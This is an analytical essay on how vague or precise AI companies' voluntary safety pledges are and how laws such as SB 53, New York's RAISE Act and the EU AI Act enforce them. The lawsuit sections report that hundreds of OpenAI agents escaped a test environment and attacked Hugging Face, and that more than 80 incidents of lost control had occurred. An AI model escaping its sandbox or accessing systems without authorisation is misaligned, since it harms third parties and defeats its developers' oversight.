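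The companies' replies made the accusation seem well founded. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should have to follow only American rules. Others worried about leaks of intellectual property and delays to releases. None of the quoted replies included the obvious defence that the companies had never promised such testing.

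Readers of the newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, then asked where the promise was. The newsletter's author reviewed the evidence and concluded that the companies had probably made some kind of verbal agreement and violated its spirit, but that it would be wrong to accuse them of breaking a specific written commitment. Another reader suggested that the whole agreement was the chair's statement, which contains no specific commitments. The author accepted that, if so, the companies hadn't violated it, and rewrote the article's opening (Center for AI Safety).

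The only documented correction in this dispute therefore came from an accuser. By May 2024, the institute itself described the Bletchley outcome modestly, as an agreement "to collaborate on safety evaluations" (UK AI Safety Institute).

The companies gained from this confusion because they got credit at the summit for a firm promise, but the text turned out not to be firm when critics tried to hold them to it. They may not have planned this. Contradicting a prime minister in public is awkward, particularly while negotiating with the government about what access to give. But a company that knowingly lets people misunderstand its promise can't complain much about the accusation that follows.

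Politicians have reasons to overstate the commitments they obtain from companies. President Biden called the White House commitments of 2023 "real" and "concrete", according to Transformer. Campaigners who rely on such descriptions risk accusing a company of breaking a promise it did not make.

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power that AI companies use to train and run models. OpenAI made this promise to the public rather than to a government, and it seems much easier to check than anything in the Seoul text because it includes a number.

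*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one source who said the company never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The source listed several possible meanings, and the table shows each as a yearly share of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
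| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 2% | 2% | 2% | 14% |

On the strictest reading, OpenAI owed the team ten times as much in the first year as on the loosest.

About half a dozen sources told Kahn that the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and between reviews managers routinely turned down the team's requests for extra capacity. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. About 25 members were left by then. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

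On the strictest reading, the sources' account shows a clear breach. On the other two readings, OpenAI may not have been late, because it still had more than three years to deliver and the sources gave no figure for what the team received. OpenAI could also have argued that it had promised the computing power to an effort that other teams might continue. It made neither argument to Kahn and didn't respond to requests for comment. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, thanked Leike in a public post and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. The passages Kahn quotes don't mention the 20%.

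Outsiders could learn about this only from insiders. A clause in OpenAI's exit agreements let the company cancel the vested shares of former employees who criticised it, and some sources stayed anonymous for fear of that. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was removing it. The clause had lowered the chance that anyone would notice a breach, however precisely OpenAI had worded the promise.

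Once the story was published, people could repeat it in one sentence. That July, five US senators, led by Brian Schatz, wrote to Altman and asked, among other things, whether OpenAI would honour the 20% commitment. Altman answered publicly that the company was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company".

OpenAI kept the number but changed what it measured. In 2023, it had promised a share of its computing power to one research programme on controlling very powerful AI. The later wording, "safety efforts" across the whole company, could also include filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT, which OpenAI would have to pay for anyway. A checkable promise must define what the company is counting as well as give a figure, and OpenAI had left itself room to choose the definition later.

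### How far each accusation travelled

| Dispute | Could outsiders see what happened? | Did people agree that it was a breach? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes, within days | No. Google denied it, and ministers gave no verdict | A protest, a letter from 60 parliamentarians, and the names of some testers |
| Access for the UK institute | Partly, through Politico's reporting | No. One accuser withdrew the claim of a broken written promise | A corrected newsletter |
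| OpenAI's 20% | Only after insiders talked | Largely, though OpenAI later described the promise more broadly | A question from five senators and a restated promise |

The accusation against Google rested on loosely worded clauses, yet it reached more legislators than the one against OpenAI, so precise wording alone didn't determine how far an accusation spread. Anyone could compare a model's release date with the date of its model card, and PauseAI had volunteers who were willing to write to their representatives. But the campaigners couldn't get agreement that Google had breached its commitments. Google flatly denied it, and nobody with authority contradicted the denial.

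The number in OpenAI's promise is probably why the senators could ask a yes-or-no question and why OpenAI never told Kahn that it had kept the promise. But the number didn't get the superalignment team the computing power it had been promised.

Three disputes are weak evidence, especially since they differ in more than the wording of the commitments. Pressure also depends on which company is convenient to accuse. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that the group had concentrated on Google because it was close by. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, as late as Google's first model card, and declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4 when the letter came out.

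The nuclear freeze campaign's demand was much easier to judge. In 1980, the American arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Each is a specific activity. Other countries' seismometers can detect most underground tests, and satellites can photograph new missile bases. Production is easier to hide, but a government caught building a new warhead couldn't have defended itself by saying that its approach to production was appropriate. People with no technical training could understand the demand and would have recognized a breach. Around a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the next year. Despite this support, neither government adopted the freeze, so there was never a commitment to hold them to.

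PauseAI has since moved toward a simpler demand. In February 2026, it and other groups led more than 300 people past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, asking the companies' chief executives to publicly back a pause in frontier development (PauseAI (2026)). Anyone can check whether an executive has made such a statement without reading paragraph VIII of a summit document. A reporter at the march found that the marchers they asked hadn't followed that week's biggest AI policy story, and concluded that the call had reached well beyond people who track the subject (Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*). The march was still small, though, and "a pause in the development of frontier AI" would need much more definition if anyone agreed to it.

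### Evidence from other industries

The chemical industry has been making voluntary promises for much longer than AI developers have. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in chemical companies collapsed. The main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow principles and management codes on health, safety and the environment. In its early years, the programme had no outside verification or explicit penalties.

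In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' plants with those of other chemical companies from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. They used the toxic emissions data that American law required plants to report, and took account of each plant's size and line of business. They found no evidence that joining had made members improve faster. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

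This is a warning for AI pledges, but it isn't direct evidence about vagueness. King and Lenox studied a programme without sanctions, and more precise codes might also have failed without them. Companies also chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that the emissions figures don't show. The biggest difference from AI is that every large plant had to report the same emissions, whether or not its owner had promised anything. King and Lenox could discover the problem only because of this reporting, and nobody has a comparable figure for how thoroughly AI companies test their models.

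In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined when promises change conduct. They studied whether compliance improved at American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to police themselves under an Environmental Protection Agency programme. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were less likely to do so.

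The first of these findings fits the disputes above. Google named its testers while parliamentarians and reporters were watching, although a public campaign is a much weaker form of surveillance than regular inspections. The finding about threats gives voluntary pledges some support, since it suggests that companies can keep promises they make freely. But all these plants were already subject to a law that defined violations, and inspectors could detect them. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. Their results therefore best support voluntary AI commitments that are already backed by some law.

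Lauren Kogen's 2024 study is closer to the AI trackers. It examines how campaigners used the index published by Ranking Digital Rights, a project that scores large technology and telecommunications companies on their published policies on privacy and free expression. Kogen treats the index as a communication tool whose scores campaigners can turn into their own stories and arguments, and a score doesn't put pressure on a company until somebody does this.

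The method carries over well because Ranking Digital Rights applies one published standard to every company, much as the AI trackers do. A tracker's grade can give people a shared verdict where the pledge's wording doesn't. But campaigners' use of an index isn't evidence that the index changed companies' behavior. A company can also dispute the tracker's standard, which it never agreed to, more easily than it can dispute its own words.

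### The case that any pledge helps

Some people who track AI companies think public commitments are useful even when imperfect. AI Lab Watch argues that a company that identifies a good action should both take it and announce it. An announcement draws attention to the action, makes the company more likely to follow through, and may prompt rivals to do the same.

The disputes give this view some support. Without the Seoul text, the parliamentarians could have called Google's release careless, but not a broken promise. Leike's complaint about computing power also meant more because OpenAI had promised so much of it. An employee who objects to a rushed launch has a stronger case if they can quote the company's own words, even if a manager can dispute what they mean. Several people told Transformer in 2024 that the White House commitments also served as a quick first step, letting policymakers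 see possible rules in action before writing them into law.

The expression supports them too. A company that has promised nothing can't be accused of breaking its word, so the expected cost of such a breach is zero. In the earlier example, the expected cost under the vaguest promise was $5 million, which is a small deterrent but better than none.

The comparison changes if the company would otherwise have made a clearer promise, or if the vague one makes people less watchful. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action while the company changes nothing. The Bletchley agreement may be an example, since many people believed for months that companies had promised the UK access to their models. A government that thinks it already has a promise has less reason to negotiate for one. But OpenAI and Anthropic made specific early-access agreements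 with the American institute later in 2024, so the confusion in Britain didn't prevent firmer arrangements elsewhere.

Campaigners can also use a pledge that a company seems to have broken to argue for a law. PauseAI's briefing gives this as a reason for pursuing Google, and Miller told TIME that it was time for "real regulation". Bankston and the Center for AI Safety drew the same conclusion from their own cases. Here too it helps if people agree about the breach, because a legislator can build a speech on a promise that a company plainly broke. The Bletchley case would have been a poor choice, because the companies' lawyers could have disputed whether the companies had made the promise at all.

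## When a promise becomes legally enforceable

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment can still face a penalty if it misled the public about that commitment. A legislature can also require companies to follow their own safety rules. In either case, a court may have to decide whether a company did what it said it would, which is harder when the wording is vague.

### Deception and puffery

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the states have similar laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, set out its test for deception in 1983. A company deceives people if it makes a statement or leaves something out, and:

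1. this is likely to mislead them;
2. they are interpreting it reasonably in the circumstances;
3. it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

A company can break the law by describing its safety work falsely, even if it had no duty to do the work. But courts won't hold it liable for a vague boast, which they call puffery, because nobody is entitled to rely on one.

In the best-known case, Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." A jury sided with Pizza Hut, and the trial judge banned the slogan and awarded about $468,000. A federal appeals court reversed the decision in 2000. It said puffery could be either an exaggerated boast that no reasonable buyer would rely on or a claim of superiority so general that it amounts to an opinion. The slogan on its own was puffery because nobody can measure "better". The court thought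 it became a misleading factual claim when Papa John's ran it alongside advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the claim affected what people bought.

Courts treat claims about security in much the same way. In 2020, the software company SolarWinds discovered that hackers had broken into its products. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, later sued the company for fraud. In July 2024, a federal judge dismissed the claims based on press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which SolarWinds praised its commitment to security in general terms. The judge let the agency pursue its claims about a page on the company's website that described specific password rules and limits on access. The agency dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the page was false.

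Under this test, a company is unlikely to be liable for saying it is "empowering trust and safety teams", but it could be liable for claiming to have an insider-threat programme when it has none. Signatories to the 2026 White House accord face even less legal risk from its language, which says they "believe" that companies "should" adopt controls. In 2017, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that Hewlett-Packard hadn't defrauded investors by promoting a code of ethics that its chief executive then violated. The court considered such a code aspirational because it describes how people should behave without guaranteeing that they always will.

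Deception law is also hard to apply to promises about the future, because a promise isn't false just because the company later breaks it. A plaintiff usually has to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or that it was misdescribing what it was already doing. OpenAI's July 2023 promise of 20% of its computing power gave a figure, but a court would still have needed evidence of what managers intended at the time. It can also be hard to show that a promise was material, meaning that it was likely to affect customers' decisions. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with spreadsheets may never have heard of the Seoul commitments, let alone chosen the product because of them.

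Companies have also argued that statements about their conduct are part of a public debate, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made this argument after an activist, Marc Kasky, accused it of misleading the public about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike had made the statements in press releases and letters to university officials. California's supreme court ruled 4–3 in 2002 that they were commercial speech, so the state's consumer laws could apply. Nike settled the next year. An AI company's blog post about its testing could plausibly count as commercial speech too.

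### The FTC's investigation

The FTC is investigating AI companies under its ordinary consumer protection powers. Walker (2026) reported the investigation in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* on 30 September, the day after the White House accord. At the signing, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI but, as Duball points out, left out the FTC.

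The FTC then demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. The agency confirmed the demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The marketing materials matter because a deception case compares what a company told customers with what it did.

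Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC is still gathering evidence and hasn't announced charges against either company.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can issue an order and then fine the company more than $50,000 for each violation of it. In 2020, the FTC accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption, which stops even the provider from listening in, but not providing it for most calls. Zoom settled without paying a fine, but had to run a security programme and have an outside assessor check it every two years. The FTC could bring this case because "end-to-end encryption" has a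 technical meaning, whereas Zoom could have disputed the meaning of a vaguer claim, such as that its meetings were "secure".

### Lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The suit is over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents that had escaped a test environment. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction.

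California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure, isolated environments. According to Bonta, OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents were already getting out of these environments, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also says that OpenAI broke its internal policies. A court can't normally punish a company just for ignoring an internal policy, but the breach could help show that its public assurances were misleading.

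The complaint against OpenAI concerns specific numbers as well as vague wording. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after publicly disclosing only 27. The lower number would be misleading if OpenAI had implied that it knew of no other incidents, but less clearly so if it had presented the 27 as examples.

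OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This effort may count in OpenAI's favour when a judge considers what to order, but it doesn't address the allegation about what the company said before July.

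OpenAI could also argue that "robust" monitoring is puffery. That defence would be weaker for a claim that the tests ran in an isolated environment, because whether the environment had a path to the internet is a question of fact.

The state is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be at most $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If it counted every misleading communication, the total could be far higher. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on $1,250 for each misleading communication. Bonta is also asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to take any profits it made from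 the alleged violations.

#### Cases that don't need a promise

Bonta's other claim is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the whole community shares. This claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI promised, so the loose wording of a commitment is no defence to it.

An earlier lawsuit over the same attack avoids the problem in another way. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. Duball calls this a class action, but Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, describes LASST as representing itself. The group says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the attack. This claim is probably meant to satisfy the Unfair Competition Law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property.

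The nonprofit LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's law against unauthorised access to computers when its agents breached Hugging Face. It also relies on a law that took effect in January, which stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST must still show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". It says that employees either knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it, because they had switched off safeguards and given the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended. OpenAI rejects the claims (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026) and calls the suit "completely without merit".

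Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business together. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' warnings more than their promises, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". The groups argue that the companies know they can't reliably control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent harm. A frank warning is useful evidence of what an executive knew, but using it this way could lead lawyers at other companies to advise their executives to say less.

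States have an easier time with products that consumers use directly. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over its chatbots when California filed its case, Boone reports. In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Uthmeier accuses the company and Sam Altman of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. A parent who let a child use ChatGPT because of OpenAI's safety claims clearly relied on them. It is harder to find anyone who relied on what OpenAI said about its internal test environments, though Hugging Face might have defended itself differently if it had known more.

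### Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks

Legislators can avoid some of these difficulties by making the company's own framework enforceable, as California, New York and the European Union have each done in some form.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
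| What companies publish | A framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Minimum standard | A list of subjects to cover | A list of subjects to cover | A duty to assess and reduce severe risks, with detailed steps in the Code |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
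| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

#### California

Senate Bill 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it handles about ten subjects, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from using models inside the company. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

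When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of these risks and of how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as fully as its reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The requirement to describe redactions fixes a weakness of the Seoul pledge, which let companies withhold information without telling anyone.

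SB 53 also bans a company from making materially false or misleading statements about how it is carrying out its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban is easier to enforce than ordinary deception law because the state doesn't have to find a customer who relied on the statement.

But the law doesn't set a level of safety. A company has to describe its thresholds, but it can choose high ones. Suppose company A's framework promises to test every three months whether its models can help with biological weapons, and company B's promises to test "at appropriate intervals". Both then go five months without a test. Company A has broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million, while company B can argue that five months was appropriate. The clearer promise therefore carries more legal risk, which gives company A a reason to copy B's wording when it next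 revises its framework. It can do so as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Even a weak framework exposes a company to some scrutiny. Anyone can compare it with a rival's, and a company that loosens it has to give a reason in public. If the text is empty enough, the attorney general could argue that it doesn't describe an approach. But a company with good lawyers could probably comply with the law by publishing a framework that SaferAI would score badly.

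Companies can also decide which promises to put within the law's reach. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025, and OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework. Promises that appear only in their better-known safety policies may remain voluntary. This is defensible, because a company may be willing to try an ambitious safeguard only if failing at it isn't illegal. But a reader who hears that a law now enforces "the company's safety framework" could easily assume this means the better-known policy.

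#### The Midas Project's allegation

In September 2026, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI may have violated SB 53 when it released its Astra models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and that the group said OpenAI had not done so.

This accusation is stronger than most that campaigners made under the Seoul pledge, because outsiders can see whether a company has published a document, and SB 53 ties the summary's deadline to the model's release. It is still debatable whether a passage in a model card counts as an assessment, and whether OpenAI made the promise in a document that the law covers.

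The Midas Project had made a similar allegation in February over GPT-5.3-Codex and the framework wording that OpenAI called ambiguous. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. A reply like this usually ends the matter when a pledge is voluntary, but under SB 53 a judge could decide what the wording meant. That would happen only if the attorney general brought a case, because campaigners can't sue under the law themselves. Bonta's November lawsuit centres on the Hugging Face attack, so it may leave both of The Midas Project's complaints unresolved.

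OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that expects to be regulated anyway may prefer rules that bind its competitors equally.

#### New York

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, came close to setting a real minimum standard. The version legislators passed that June would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban, brought the text close to that of California's law, and cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

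New York's final law gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Having specialists read the frameworks could matter as much as the penalties. But New York, like California, mostly enforces what a company chose to write in its framework.

"Unreasonable risk" is also vague, and the companies had complained about it, but courts are used to such wording. Judges and juries decide whether drivers, doctors and manufacturers acted reasonably, and their decisions gradually make the standard clearer. A voluntary pledge that says "appropriate" never gets clearer this way because nobody has the authority to interpret it.

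#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply whatever the company's own safety framework contains.

The European Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how companies can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Companies can choose to sign the Code and use it to show that they comply. Those that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral signed the whole Code, although it had never published the framework it promised in Seoul.

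Signatories must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They have to define levels of risk in advance and justify the ones they accept. They also have to protect model weights against insiders and outside attackers other than governments. The White House commitment on weight security lacked this kind of detail.

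A company still chooses its own levels, so it could try to write a weak framework here too, but the Commission can reject its reasoning, demand information and restrict the model. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million. California's $1 million fine would be 0.005% of that turnover, and far less than the $25 million gain from an early release in the earlier example.

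Europe's weakness is that the public sees less than in California, where campaigners can read a company's framework but can't challenge its standard in court. In Europe, a company sends the full framework to the Commission's AI Office and has to publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. Officials can challenge the standard, but outsiders may not know enough to tell whether they do.

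### How to write a better commitment

Legislators can't replace every voluntary commitment with laws at once, and companies will probably keep making new ones. Wang and colleagues recommend making future commitments precise, targeted at particular kinds of company, and publicly verifiable. They add that drafters can put the details in an appendix to keep the main text readable, and that companies should report regularly in a standard format.

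Wang and colleagues give an example of why the format matters. Salesforce claimed to have met the promise on outside reporting because it ran a bug bounty, but it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems. A standard form with the question "Does your bounty cover AI models?" would have made the omission clear.

The 2024 White House commitments on image-based sexual abuse followed some of this advice. Wang and colleagues note that Meta and Microsoft have different duties because they run different platforms. The commitments' AI section made similar distinctions. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test their models to stop them producing abusive images, while Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages for others to train on, agreed only to measures about its data. The text is well targeted but still not very precise, since the five developers promised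 to remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model".

American officials already write much stricter agreements for foreign investments. They have to consider whether an agreement would reduce the danger if the company followed it (effective), whether someone could confirm compliance (verifiable), whether anyone would be watching (monitorable), and what would happen if the company broke it (enforceable). Connor Martin applied this legal test to the accord for the Council on Foreign Relations. In 2024, the government disclosed that T-Mobile had paid $60 million for breaking such an agreement, after the company failed to prevent and promptly report unauthorised access to sensitive data.

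T-Mobile had a strong reason to accept the terms, because it needed the government's approval for a merger. AI companies needed no such approval in 2023 or 2026. The government could create a similar incentive by writing safety commitments into its contracts to buy AI, and it could then sue a company that broke them.

#### One clause, rewritten

In their third White House commitment, companies agreed to limit access to unreleased model weights, establish "a robust insider threat detection program" and keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment". A version that filled in all seven parts of a checkable promise might read:

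> Each company on the attached list of frontier developers will protect the weights of every unreleased model it trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It will give access only to people on a written list, which a named executive will review every 90 days. It will record every attempt to copy the weights and investigate each unapproved attempt within 24 hours. Its defences will withstand a 30-day theft attempt by an outside team, some of whose members start with an ordinary employee's access. An inspector chosen by the government will check these three duties by 31 March each year. By 30 April, the company will publish the inspector's pass-or-fail verdict on each. A company that fails will fix the problem and pass a new inspection within 60 days. If it doesn't, or if it publishes no verdict, the government will remove it from the public list of signatories.

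| Part | 2023 clause | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Every signatory | Listed frontier developers |
| What they do | Limit access, detect insider threats, store weights securely | Keep an access list, investigate copying, withstand a staged theft |
| To what | Unreleased weights | Unreleased weights of models above a set size |
| To what standard | "Robust", "appropriately secure" | 90 days, 24 hours, no theft in 30 days |
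| By when | Start date only | 31 March and 30 April each year |
| Evidence | Missing | An inspector's published verdict |
| Consequence | Missing | Repairs within 60 days, or removal from the list |

Palantir and Scale AI would probably not be on the list of developers, so nobody would have to decide whether they deserved a zero for not protecting model weights they didn't have. Two people who read the same verdict would agree on whether a listed company had passed. They might still disagree about what "ordinary" access means, so the inspector would need to define it in an appendix.

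The requirement to fix problems addresses a point Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology makes in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). She thinks outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. Without measurement standards, a way to tell the right people about failures, mandatory repairs and clear responsibilities, she thinks testing could become a "checkbox exercise".

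By the foreign-investment test, the new clause is verifiable and monitorable but only partly effective, because a team that imitates criminals and employees can't show that the weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service. It is also barely enforceable, since the worst outcome is removal from a list. But it would help with the legal routes to enforcement. A company that announced a pass after failing would have made a false statement of fact, which is hard to defend as puffery. If the company copied the clause into its Californian framework, breaking it could cost up to $1 million.

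### What precision costs

A company that would sign the 2023 clause might refuse the new one. Staging a 30-day theft is expensive, and executives may not want an inspector they didn't choose. Meta did not sign the Code of Practice, and xAI signed only part of it. Most of the other leading Western developers signed it, even though it is long and detailed, but they had a legal reason to do so, which makes the Code weaker evidence about purely voluntary pledges. A government that worries about losing signatories could offer a basic pledge and a strict one, and publish who had signed each so that the public could see what each company had refused.

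Precise rules also go out of date quickly, while vague ones last longer only because they don't specify exactly what companies must do. The limit of 10²⁶ operations would not cover a dangerous model trained more efficiently, and a test that stops today's thieves may not stop AI-assisted ones in two years. The usual remedy is to keep such details in an appendix with an expiry date and name who will update it. SB 53 does something similar by requiring a state department to review its definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes.

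Disclosing security details is a more serious concern, because it helps thieves. Even a bare "fail" would show them which company to attack. The rewritten clause reduces this danger by limiting publication to three verdicts, and it could let a company repair a serious weakness before the inspector announces it. The inspectors would still know a great deal, so the government would have to vet them and keep their number small.

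The hardest objection to specific promises is that companies may do only what the text requires. If a company promises to survive a 30-day test every year, managers may prepare for the test and relax afterward. A company that had taken "appropriately secure" seriously might have spent more on security than the new clause requires. The inspector could reduce this problem by choosing the dates at random. The drafters could also keep the broad promise and make the specific duties a minimum. Similarly, under traffic law, a driver who stays under the speed limit can still be guilty of careless driving, but the police don't have to prove carelessness to fine someone for speeding.
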